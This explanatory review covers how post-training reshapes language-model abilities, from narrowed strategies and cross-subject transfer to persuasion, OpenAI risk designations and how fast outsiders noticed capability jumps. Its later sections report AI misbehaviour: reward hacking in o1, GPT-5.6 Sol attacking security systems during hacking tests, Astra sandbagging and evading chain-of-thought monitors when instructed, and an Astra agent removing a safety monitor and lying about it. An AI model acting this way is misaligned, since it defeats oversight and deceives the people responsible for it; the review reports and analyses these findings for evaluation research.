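Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after maths training to see how the reasoning had changed. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 responses from each version. A language model described the strategy in each response, then grouped the responses that used the same strategy, without information about which version had written them. A second model checked the results.

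The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). One programming question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model used three methods across 16 responses. Half of the responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. After training, all 16 responses used binary search.

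The trained model also gave 487 responses, out of 3,840 (12.7%), that used strategies absent from the base model's responses to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of matching positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

This is weaker evidence of new strategies than it looks, because 16 samples can miss strategies the base model already uses. A strategy used in 5% of the base model's attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, and one used in 1% has an 85% chance. A second batch of 16 base responses would also include some strategies missing from the first, and comparing the trained model's results with that batch would show how much of the 12.7% is due to training. In the binary-search example, at least, a method that the base model used rarely or never became the usual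 one after training.

### How choosing between strategies could explain both results

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely. This shift carries over to a new problem to the extent that the language model represents the two problems in similar ways. If training continues to its limit, with an extremely weak penalty on drift, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive, and they keep their old proportions relative to one another. The chance of picking a strategy that works on the new problem is then

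P(works, after training) = P₀(favoured and works) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the base model's probability on the new problem and "favoured" refers to the strategies that survive. Suppose the base model uses algebra 50% of the time, geometry 20% and a search through all the cases 30%, and training favours algebra and geometry. Geometry's share rises to 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and the search disappears. If only geometry works on the new problem, the model improves. If only the search works, the model loses the problem completely.

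With 1,000 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 increases the chance of solving it at least once from about 10% to almost 100%, while raising it from 50% to 99% makes almost no difference. Coverage therefore grows when training makes rare but successful strategies more common, and shrinks when training suppresses them.

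The result relies on strong assumptions:

- All problems share one fixed library of strategies.
- The features that the model uses to compare problems stay the same during training, and no two training problems overlap in them.
- In the analysis of coverage, a strategy that works always produces the right answer, so the model never makes a slip in carrying it out.

Real maths problems overlap a great deal, and models make mistakes. On CodeContests, most of the gain in pass@1 came from higher accuracy on problems that both versions could solve, which might reflect better choices of strategy or fewer mistakes. More importantly, a model with a fixed library of strategies can't learn a new one. The mathematics proves that coverage can widen without new strategies, but not that this happened on BoxNet.

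### From maths to other subjects

If reasoning training brings out a general skill, training on maths alone should also improve other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many had improved at maths but not elsewhere. Gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate written solutions. The researchers then tested this difference directly by training Qwen3-14B-Base on maths with each method.

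The reinforcement-learning version improved on all eight tests outside maths. The version that imitated a larger Qwen model's reasoning did nearly as well on AIME 2024 (52.0% compared with 55.7%), but its score for following format instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which changes it less than copying another model's text does. Measurements of the two versions' internal activations and word choices supported this.

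Cheng and colleagues used the same base model and the same source of maths problems, and obtained less encouraging results. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on maths:

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
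| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
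| ToolUse (calling a tool correctly) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Even in Huan and colleagues' results, maths improved far more than most other subjects. In log-odds, the gain was 2.1 on AIME 2024, 0.6 on GPQA, 0.5 on LiveCodeBench and almost nothing on IFEval.

Their main measure, the transferability index, makes transfer look larger than this. It divides the average proportional gain in other subjects by the average proportional gain in maths, and it came to about 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. A very low starting score inflates a proportional gain, and ACPBench supplied about 87% of the total gain on other reasoning tasks, while CoQA supplied about 88% on the rest. Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so the starting score of 10.7% probably reflects answers that the marking program couldn't read.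 The starting score on CoQA is also suspect, because a model that can answer 42% of very hard science questions should manage more than 10% of simple questions about a passage. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

### Why Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions

Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same maths problems, but their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of Cheng and colleagues' 14 tests outside maths. Some of the differences are tiny, but others, such as those on MC-TACO and ToolUse, are substantial.

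Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the two models started with different preferences among strategies. Suppose training favours strategies A and B, while B and C are the ones that work on a new task:

| | A | B | C | D | Picks a working strategy before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Second model | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

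Training improves the first model by stopping it from using D, which never works, but makes the second worse by stopping it from using C, which does work. The planning scores are somewhat similar, with Qwen rising to 66.1 and Gemma falling to 65.0. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't measure which strategies the models used on these tasks, so this interpretation is untested.

A simpler difference between the models is that Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been instruction-tuned. Qwen could therefore have gained from learning to answer questions properly, and Gemma could have lost some of what its earlier training had taught it. This would explain why Qwen improved and Gemma declined on ACPBench and MC-TACO, where Gemma started well ahead.

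The same explanation may apply to the loss on ToolUse. When a prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, the base version of Qwen correctly made a single tool call. After maths training, Qwen made the same call, but then asked for the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so it failed. It still chose the right tool but didn't stop, as base models often don't. Not every loss was of this kind. On a HaluEval question, the trained Qwen answered in the right format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first.

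To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model on the same problems.

### Training models that can already reason

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, on 16 tests of maths, code and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others.

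These averages are poor evidence of what good training does. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. Without two coding models that gained 25 and 30 points, the average gain within the trained subjects would disappear. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the subject.

In a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one subject at a time. Maths training raised maths scores by about 3 points and helped with code, but scores in law, medicine and finance fell. Training on code didn't help with those three subjects either. This supports the idea that gains depend on how well a task fits the training, since maths and code both benefit from exact step-by-step work. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better, gaining 6.5 points in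 maths and 1.4 points elsewhere.

Before the experiment began, the small model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had presumably learned to write long solutions and finish with a clear answer. The base version of Qwen had not, which probably explains some of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. The first round of reasoning training can raise many scores by teaching general habits, while later rounds mostly improve the subject they cover.

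### Training on conversation also improved maths

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, either competition maths or ordinary chat requests, with rewards from either an automatic answer check or a reward model. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

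| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did, although the model never saw a reference answer. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the model's score to 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval. So few prompts probably didn't teach the model much maths or programming, which is good evidence that it already had these abilities. The maths-trained model scored slightly higher on the AIME, at 14.3% against 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

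Better formatting explains little of the improvement in maths. On MATH500, the share of answers with correct reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6% after maths training, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Formatting may explain more of the improvement in code. Qwen3-8B-Base scored only 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the 4-billion-parameter model, but reached 85 to 90 after any of four kinds of training. The larger model was probably not that much worse at programming, so its low starting score more likely reflects trouble with the test's format.

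Open-ended conversation improved most when training used both chat prompts and the reward model. Another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave all the models lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained model first. These results fit all three readings, since a little training of almost any kind made existing maths and coding abilities more accessible, several abilities rose together, and the method best suited to conversation improved conversation most.

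### Puzzle training that improved mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no maths. The model couldn't solve any of the test puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then ran two versions of reinforcement learning, one with a bonus for correct solutions that were unusual for the model.

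| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

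Puzzle training more than doubled coverage on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very hard problems. Imitation supplied 7 of the 20 points gained there and nearly all of the gain on AIME 2025. This differs from Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation often harms other abilities, perhaps because this model rarely reasoned at length before. After imitating puzzle solutions, it planned and checked its work on maths problems far more often. The maths knowledge must have come from earlier training, but the model may have lacked a way of using it. If so, learning one skill let the model use knowledge it already had in another subject, as some versions of joint release predict. Maths still had some influence, because the model learned the skill from another model that had trained on maths.

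After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model pursued its first idea for longer. On maths problems, it put forward tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. This resembles the loss of strategies in Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model. The bonus restored some of the lost behaviour, and Maniparambil and colleagues credit this for the extra coverage. But on the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts showed the recovery patterns they looked for, so something else must explain most of those successes. Only 24 of 512 attempts succeeded, so luck may have decided which version solved some of these problems.

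The tests also stopped at 32 attempts. The Qwen base model that Cheng and colleagues tested needed more than 256 attempts to catch up on AIME 2024, so a gain at 32 doesn't show that the original model couldn't solve the same problems with more attempts.

### How far small models can speak for frontier systems

All the models in these controlled experiments had between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and most were Qwen models or built on them. Qwen and Gemma behaved differently, so there is good reason not to assume that a third family would behave like either, let alone a commercial model with undisclosed training. The experiments establish that maths training can leave other abilities unchanged or damage them, and that coverage can rise or fall, but they can't show how often these outcomes occur in the largest models.

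The little evidence available suggests that larger models are no better at carrying skills across subjects. Hu and colleagues compared different sizes of the same open models, up to 32 billion parameters, and found that gains in the trained subjects grew more with size than gains in other subjects.

Training length is a bigger gap. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage after 200 training steps, and Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight chips. Companies train for much longer, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for coverage. Cheng and colleagues extended their Qwen runs to 350 steps, but they used the longer runs to study single-attempt scores, which can't show whether coverage would have recovered. With maths-only training, those scores kept improving at a fairly steady rate for each doubling of compute, while the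 gains from training on maths and code began to level off.

A commercial model may also improve in many subjects because its developer trained it on them, as DeepSeek did with R1. Broad improvement in such a model is therefore weak evidence that training in one subject improves performance in others.

Outsiders can't run the coverage test on o1 because OpenAI hasn't released its base model. GPT-4o's low AIME score after a vote among 64 answers can't replace that test, since a vote can miss a right answer that coverage would count. DeepSeek has released both R1 and its base model, so researchers could run the test at that scale. But if the base model matched R1 on the test, some of its success might come from outputs of an earlier version of R1 in its training data.

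## Whether safety-relevant abilities rose at the same time

People worry most about joint rises in abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't cover, such as a model's knowledge of its own situation, persuasion, hacking and helping to make biological weapons. There is less evidence on these abilities than on maths. The best evidence is on persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differ only in post-training differed a lot in how persuasive they were, and the more persuasive one was less accurate. OpenAI rated o1 one level higher than GPT-4o for biological risk, but o1-preview was also much better at refusing harmful requests.

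### Ability and tendency

An ability is what a model can do when people try to get it to, while a tendency is what it usually does in a given situation. One model may be able to write a working cyberattack but refuse nearly every request for one, while a weaker model may try to break into systems without permission and fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on testing for severe risks, names the two separately, for example when it defines sandbagging as the "ability and propensity" to perform differently on a safety test than under real conditions.

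| Test | What the model faces | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking competitions | An instruction to break into a practice system | Ability |
| Persuasive conversations | An instruction to change someone's opinion | Ability |
| Jailbreak tests, such as StrongREJECT | A harmful request worded to get past the model's refusals | Tendency to refuse |
| Honeypot tests | A very hard task with a forbidden shortcut within reach | Tendency to stay within limits |

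A model's tendency to refuse questions can distort tests of its ability. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this difference explains why GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed to do worse. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. This guards against underestimating a model's ability, though it could overestimate the ability of a model that refuses questions it couldn't have answered.

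### Self-knowledge

A model that knows it is an AI, and can tell when someone is testing it, could behave well only during tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested some of the abilities this would take in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the results:

| Ability | Test | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | The Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions | Moderate |
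| Reasoning about what others believe | Questions about short stories | Strong |
| Using self-knowledge as an agent | Noticing that a task is impossible unless the model modifies itself, then doing so | Weak |
| Using others' beliefs as an agent | Tasks that depend on maintaining or causing a false belief | Weak |
| Combining the two | Following the developers' wishes only when they are watching | Weak |

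"Strong" means that the model passed at least half of the tasks at the hardest level, "moderate" that it passed at medium difficulty, and "weak" that it passed only easy tasks. GPT-4o could answer questions about itself and others much better than it could act on that knowledge. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between its exam scores and its results as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it means gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. Apollo made only a modest effort to get the best performance from the agents, so the weak results may understate what GPT-4o could do.

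Instruction tuning might improve self-knowledge more than other kinds of knowledge. It trains a model to answer as an AI assistant, which could help the model apply to itself facts about language models that it already learned in pretraining. GPT-4o's results can't test this because they cover only the finished model, and OpenAI hasn't released the base version.

### Persuasion rose and accuracy fell

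*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

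The study includes two versions of GPT-4o that are close to a matched pair. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.5 points. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training, although OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a gain of only 1.59 points. On that trend, a gain of 3.5 points would take 10^(3.5/1.59), or about 160 times as much compute. For only the models that the researchers tuned themselves, all in the same way, the gain per tenfold increase is 1.83 points, and the factor falls to about 80. Both factors are large partly because extra pretraining improves persuasion so little, the same problem that inflated the compute-equivalent gain on the letter-joining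 task.

The share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was also 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 version than for the older one. Prompting models to use facts similarly raised persuasion and lowered accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, persuasion averaged 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. With the fact-heavy prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

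The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when told to make up information, and across all the experiments, false claims had no extra effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. However, the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so that experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A better explanation is that people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. The most persuasive setups produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 15.5 were accurate and 6.6 inaccurate, while the average setup produced 5.6, of which about 4.7 were accurate and 0.9 inaccurate. Similarly, o3 gave more right answers and more invented ones than o1 on PersonQA.

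Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations did not significantly improve persuasion, though it made the models' claims more accurate. Adding a reward model worked better. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points on average to two Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the reward model only chose among replies Llama had already written, this gain fits the access reading. The method added just 0.6 points on average to commercial models, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

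These results show that post-training can greatly increase persuasion, but not that persuasion rises whenever a model becomes more useful in general. The study didn't measure what else had improved in the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which probably used several times as much pretraining compute, was less persuasive than that version of GPT-4o, so general ability isn't enough to predict how persuasive a model will be. The experiment also paid people to hold a political discussion that many of them might otherwise have avoided. In the first study, about two fifths of the effect still remained a month later.

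### Risk ratings for GPT-4o and o1

Under its first risk framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

The low ratings reflect some very weak results. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with the usual software tools and ten attempts at each. It completed 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It often began with a reasonable approach but didn't switch to another when the first one failed. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself to another machine and obtain resources, though it completed some individual steps. On its own agent tasks, METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4.

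GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. Its voice conversations had 65% of the persuasive effect of conversations with a person.

For o1, OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical threats to medium and kept persuasion at medium, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The biological risk rating therefore rose in the same release as maths and science scores, which is some evidence that these abilities rose together. However, a four-level rating is a poor measure of the size of a change. A model just below the threshold for medium can cross it with a tiny improvement, while persuasion could have improved considerably and stayed at medium. The biological rating also rose even though o1's gain on GPQA's biology questions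 was small enough to be chance. Giving someone useful help with a weapon takes different skills from answering exam questions, so neither result can be used to measure the other ability.

### Refusals improved at the same time

OpenAI also compared how GPT-4o and o1-preview responded to harmful requests, and to harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The last column treats each score as a share:

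| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (attempts to get past refusals) | 0.220 | 0.840 | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.770 | 0.960 | 2.0 |
| Harmful prompts, challenging | 0.714 | 0.934 | 1.7 |
| Harmful prompts, standard | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.7 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 0.924 | 0.976 | 1.2 |
| Harmless requests, OpenAI's own set | 0.910 | 0.930 | 0.3 |

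In log-odds, o1-preview gained more on StrongREJECT than on AIME 2024, where it gained 2.1. A model could do well on jailbreak tests by refusing everything, but o1-preview also complied with slightly more of the harmless requests, so it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

OpenAI took these results as evidence that reasoning directly makes a model more robust. The company had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering, so the gain came from training aimed at safety as well as from better reasoning. Measuring how much each contributed would require a reasoning model that never had this safety training.

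The improvement is slight evidence against Soares's prediction that good behaviour breaks down as abilities spread. But refusing harmful requests is only one kind of good behaviour. In the same announcement, OpenAI mentioned that it had seen reward hacking in o1, which a jailbreak test wouldn't detect. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing what the task's designers intended.

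### When OpenAI's models reached its later thresholds

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so its later ratings can't extend the comparison between GPT-4o and o1. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and kept only two levels, "high" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "critical" for models that could open new ones. The framework now tracks biological and chemical risk, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

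| Date | Model | Designation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | High in none of the three categories | Test results |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in hacking | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking | OpenAI says the model meets the threshold |

The first two designations don't establish that the models had the dangerous abilities, so these dates don't show that such abilities spread from biology to hacking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, which had fallen short of the threshold three months earlier, but adds a web browser and a command line. These tools may have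 made it more dangerous, but OpenAI may also have become more cautious.

OpenAI was similarly unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold for a high designation. OpenAI considers good results on all three of its hacking tests necessary but not sufficient for that designation. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

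Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the tests. It matched the older model on professional-level hacking competitions. On CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can break into web applications, it scored 90% to the older model's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, or 102 runs, so the 3-point gap is about three runs. The older model had missed the high designation because it wasn't consistent enough. A model can therefore receive a new designation after a very small change in measured ability.

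The designation for Astra is better supported. OpenAI at first said only that it couldn't rule out the critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company then had experts direct Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page.

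### Unequal thresholds

The high threshold differs by category. In biology, a model reaches it by giving someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 could. In hacking, it has to remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, it has to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A model could reach the biology threshold by advising a person who does the laboratory work, but to reach the hacking threshold it would have to do much more of the work itself.

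This difference may explain why biology came first. The task-fit reading predicts the opposite order, which is also the order CSIS observed in actual threats. But the order of OpenAI's designations doesn't count against task fit, because the thresholds clearly aren't equally hard to reach and equally easy to test. OpenAI can run thousands of practice attacks on a computer, but it can't safely test whether a novice could make a biological weapon.

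Even within biology, models reached expert level at different times on different tests. In February 2026, seven months after the first high designation, all the models OpenAI compared beat the median expert's score of only 22% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. But they all scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about fixing errors in published laboratory procedures.

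AI self-improvement lagged behind biology and hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't reach OpenAI's high threshold for it, and neither did the later GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI treated as high in the other two categories. Either models are weaker at AI research or the threshold is higher, and the designations alone don't show which.

The designations also cover several generations of models, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has linked recent gains in hacking and maths to better text prediction, which pretraining improves. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports his figures for log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and he wrote that "transformative capabilities" in the two fields emerged below 0.8. If he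 is right, hacking and maths rose together at least partly because of pretraining rather than an elicitation jump. He also noted that chain-of-thought reasoning improves abilities without lowering this error, so the measure would miss much of what reasoning training adds.

### More able but better behaved in tests

Astra is the clearest case of an ability rising while a related tendency fell. It was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less inclined to hack without permission. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically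 to respect such limits, so, as with o1-preview, the improvement was not simply a side effect of greater ability.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform on a test without being caught and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests measure ability, since Astra was following instructions. To measure tendency, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, and the monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

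But a model that can hide underperformance when told to might also be able to hide a bad tendency, so good results on tests for bad tendencies become less reassuring as this ability improves. Rare failures can also escape testing. In October 2026, the month after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA.

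## How quickly outsiders noticed each jump

Across the four episodes, outsiders took from less than a day to more than four years to notice the jump, and the delay varied as much between groups as between episodes. Specialists wrote about OpenAI's first reasoning model on the day it came out. Stock markets reacted to reasoning models four and a half months later, and Epoch AI's statistical evidence that progress had sped up came more than a year after the model's release.

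### Five dates for each episode

A single date for when people "noticed" an ability would hide these differences, so the tables below use five:

- **First public access:** people outside the company can use the ability, even if they have to pay or join a test programme.
- **First published measurement:** someone publishes test results for it.
- **Notice by specialists:** people who follow language models closely discuss it in public.
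- **Mass attention:** it attracts a very large audience or moves markets.
- **Statistical confirmation:** an analysis of many results shows that the gain, or a change in the pace of progress, goes beyond a few chosen examples.

| Episode | First public access | First published measurement | Notice by specialists | Mass attention | Statistical confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | January 2021 (early InstructGPT) | 27 January 2022 | 27 January 2022 at the latest | December 2022 (ChatGPT) | None known |
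| Chain-of-thought prompting | July 2020 (GPT-3 in AI Dungeon) | November 2021 (scratchpads), January 2022 (prompting) | July 2020 (hobbyists), 2022 (most researchers) | None separate from later products | September 2024 (Sprague and colleagues) |
| Tool-using agents | March 2023 (Auto-GPT) | November 2023 (GAIA's test of Auto-GPT) | April 2023 | April 2023 | March 2025 (METR's time horizons) |
| Reasoning models | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 27 January 2025 (after DeepSeek-R1) | December 2025 (Epoch AI) |

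Counting from first public access gives these lags:

| Episode | To measurement | To specialists | To mass attention | To statistical confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12 months | 12 months or less | 23 months | Not available |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 16 to 18 months | None for hobbyists, about 18 months for researchers | Not available | 50 months |
| Tool-using agents | 8 months | About a month | About a month | 24 months |
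| Reasoning models | None | None | 4.5 months | 15 months |

Several of these dates depend on a choice. The agent row starts with Auto-GPT rather than WebGPT because OpenAI published results for WebGPT in December 2021 but never released it. Instruction tuning has no statistical confirmation, partly because Epoch AI could extend its Capabilities Index back only to GPT-3.5, in March 2022, after OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default.

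### ChatGPT and the models before it

OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes that year's testing as a pilot with select customers. When OpenAI made the models its default on 27 January 2022, it also released a 68-page paper, according to AIwire (2022). Researchers usually cite the version by Ouyang and colleagues dated 4 March, so dating the measurement from that citation puts it five weeks too late.

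News outlets covered the change promptly and accurately. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gave an example from Leike. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them. Axios also reported the lack of progress on bias. The main results were in the news ten months before ChatGPT, but *Scale, schlep, and systems*, an essay co-drafted by the journalist Kelsey Piper, describes language models in January 2022 as still "a pretty niche scientific interest".

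OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In an interview with MIT Technology Review the following March, Schulman said that its raw ability on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from that of earlier models, and Leike said that similar models had been available for almost a year. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had also released text-davinci-003, and Ye and colleagues trace gpt-3.5-turbo, a later version of ChatGPT, back to that model. ChatGPT, a free website, became famous, while text-davinci-003, which developers paid to use through OpenAI's programming interface, did not.

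The ten months between InstructGPT becoming the default and ChatGPT's release somewhat overstate how long outsiders took to notice instruction tuning, because the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT also had a new base model. *Scale, schlep, and systems* attributes the rapid progress of these years largely to scale and only partly to "schlep", the work of turning models into usable systems. Many people who tried ChatGPT had never used a language model, so they saw the effects of several years of better pretraining and of instruction tuning all at once.

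Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days, while ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time* said it took a week. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, while *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) cited a UBS research note that gave 123 million. By either estimate, ChatGPT grew far faster than TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million users, or Instagram, which took two and a half years. The UBS analysts wrote that they could not recall a faster rise in twenty years.

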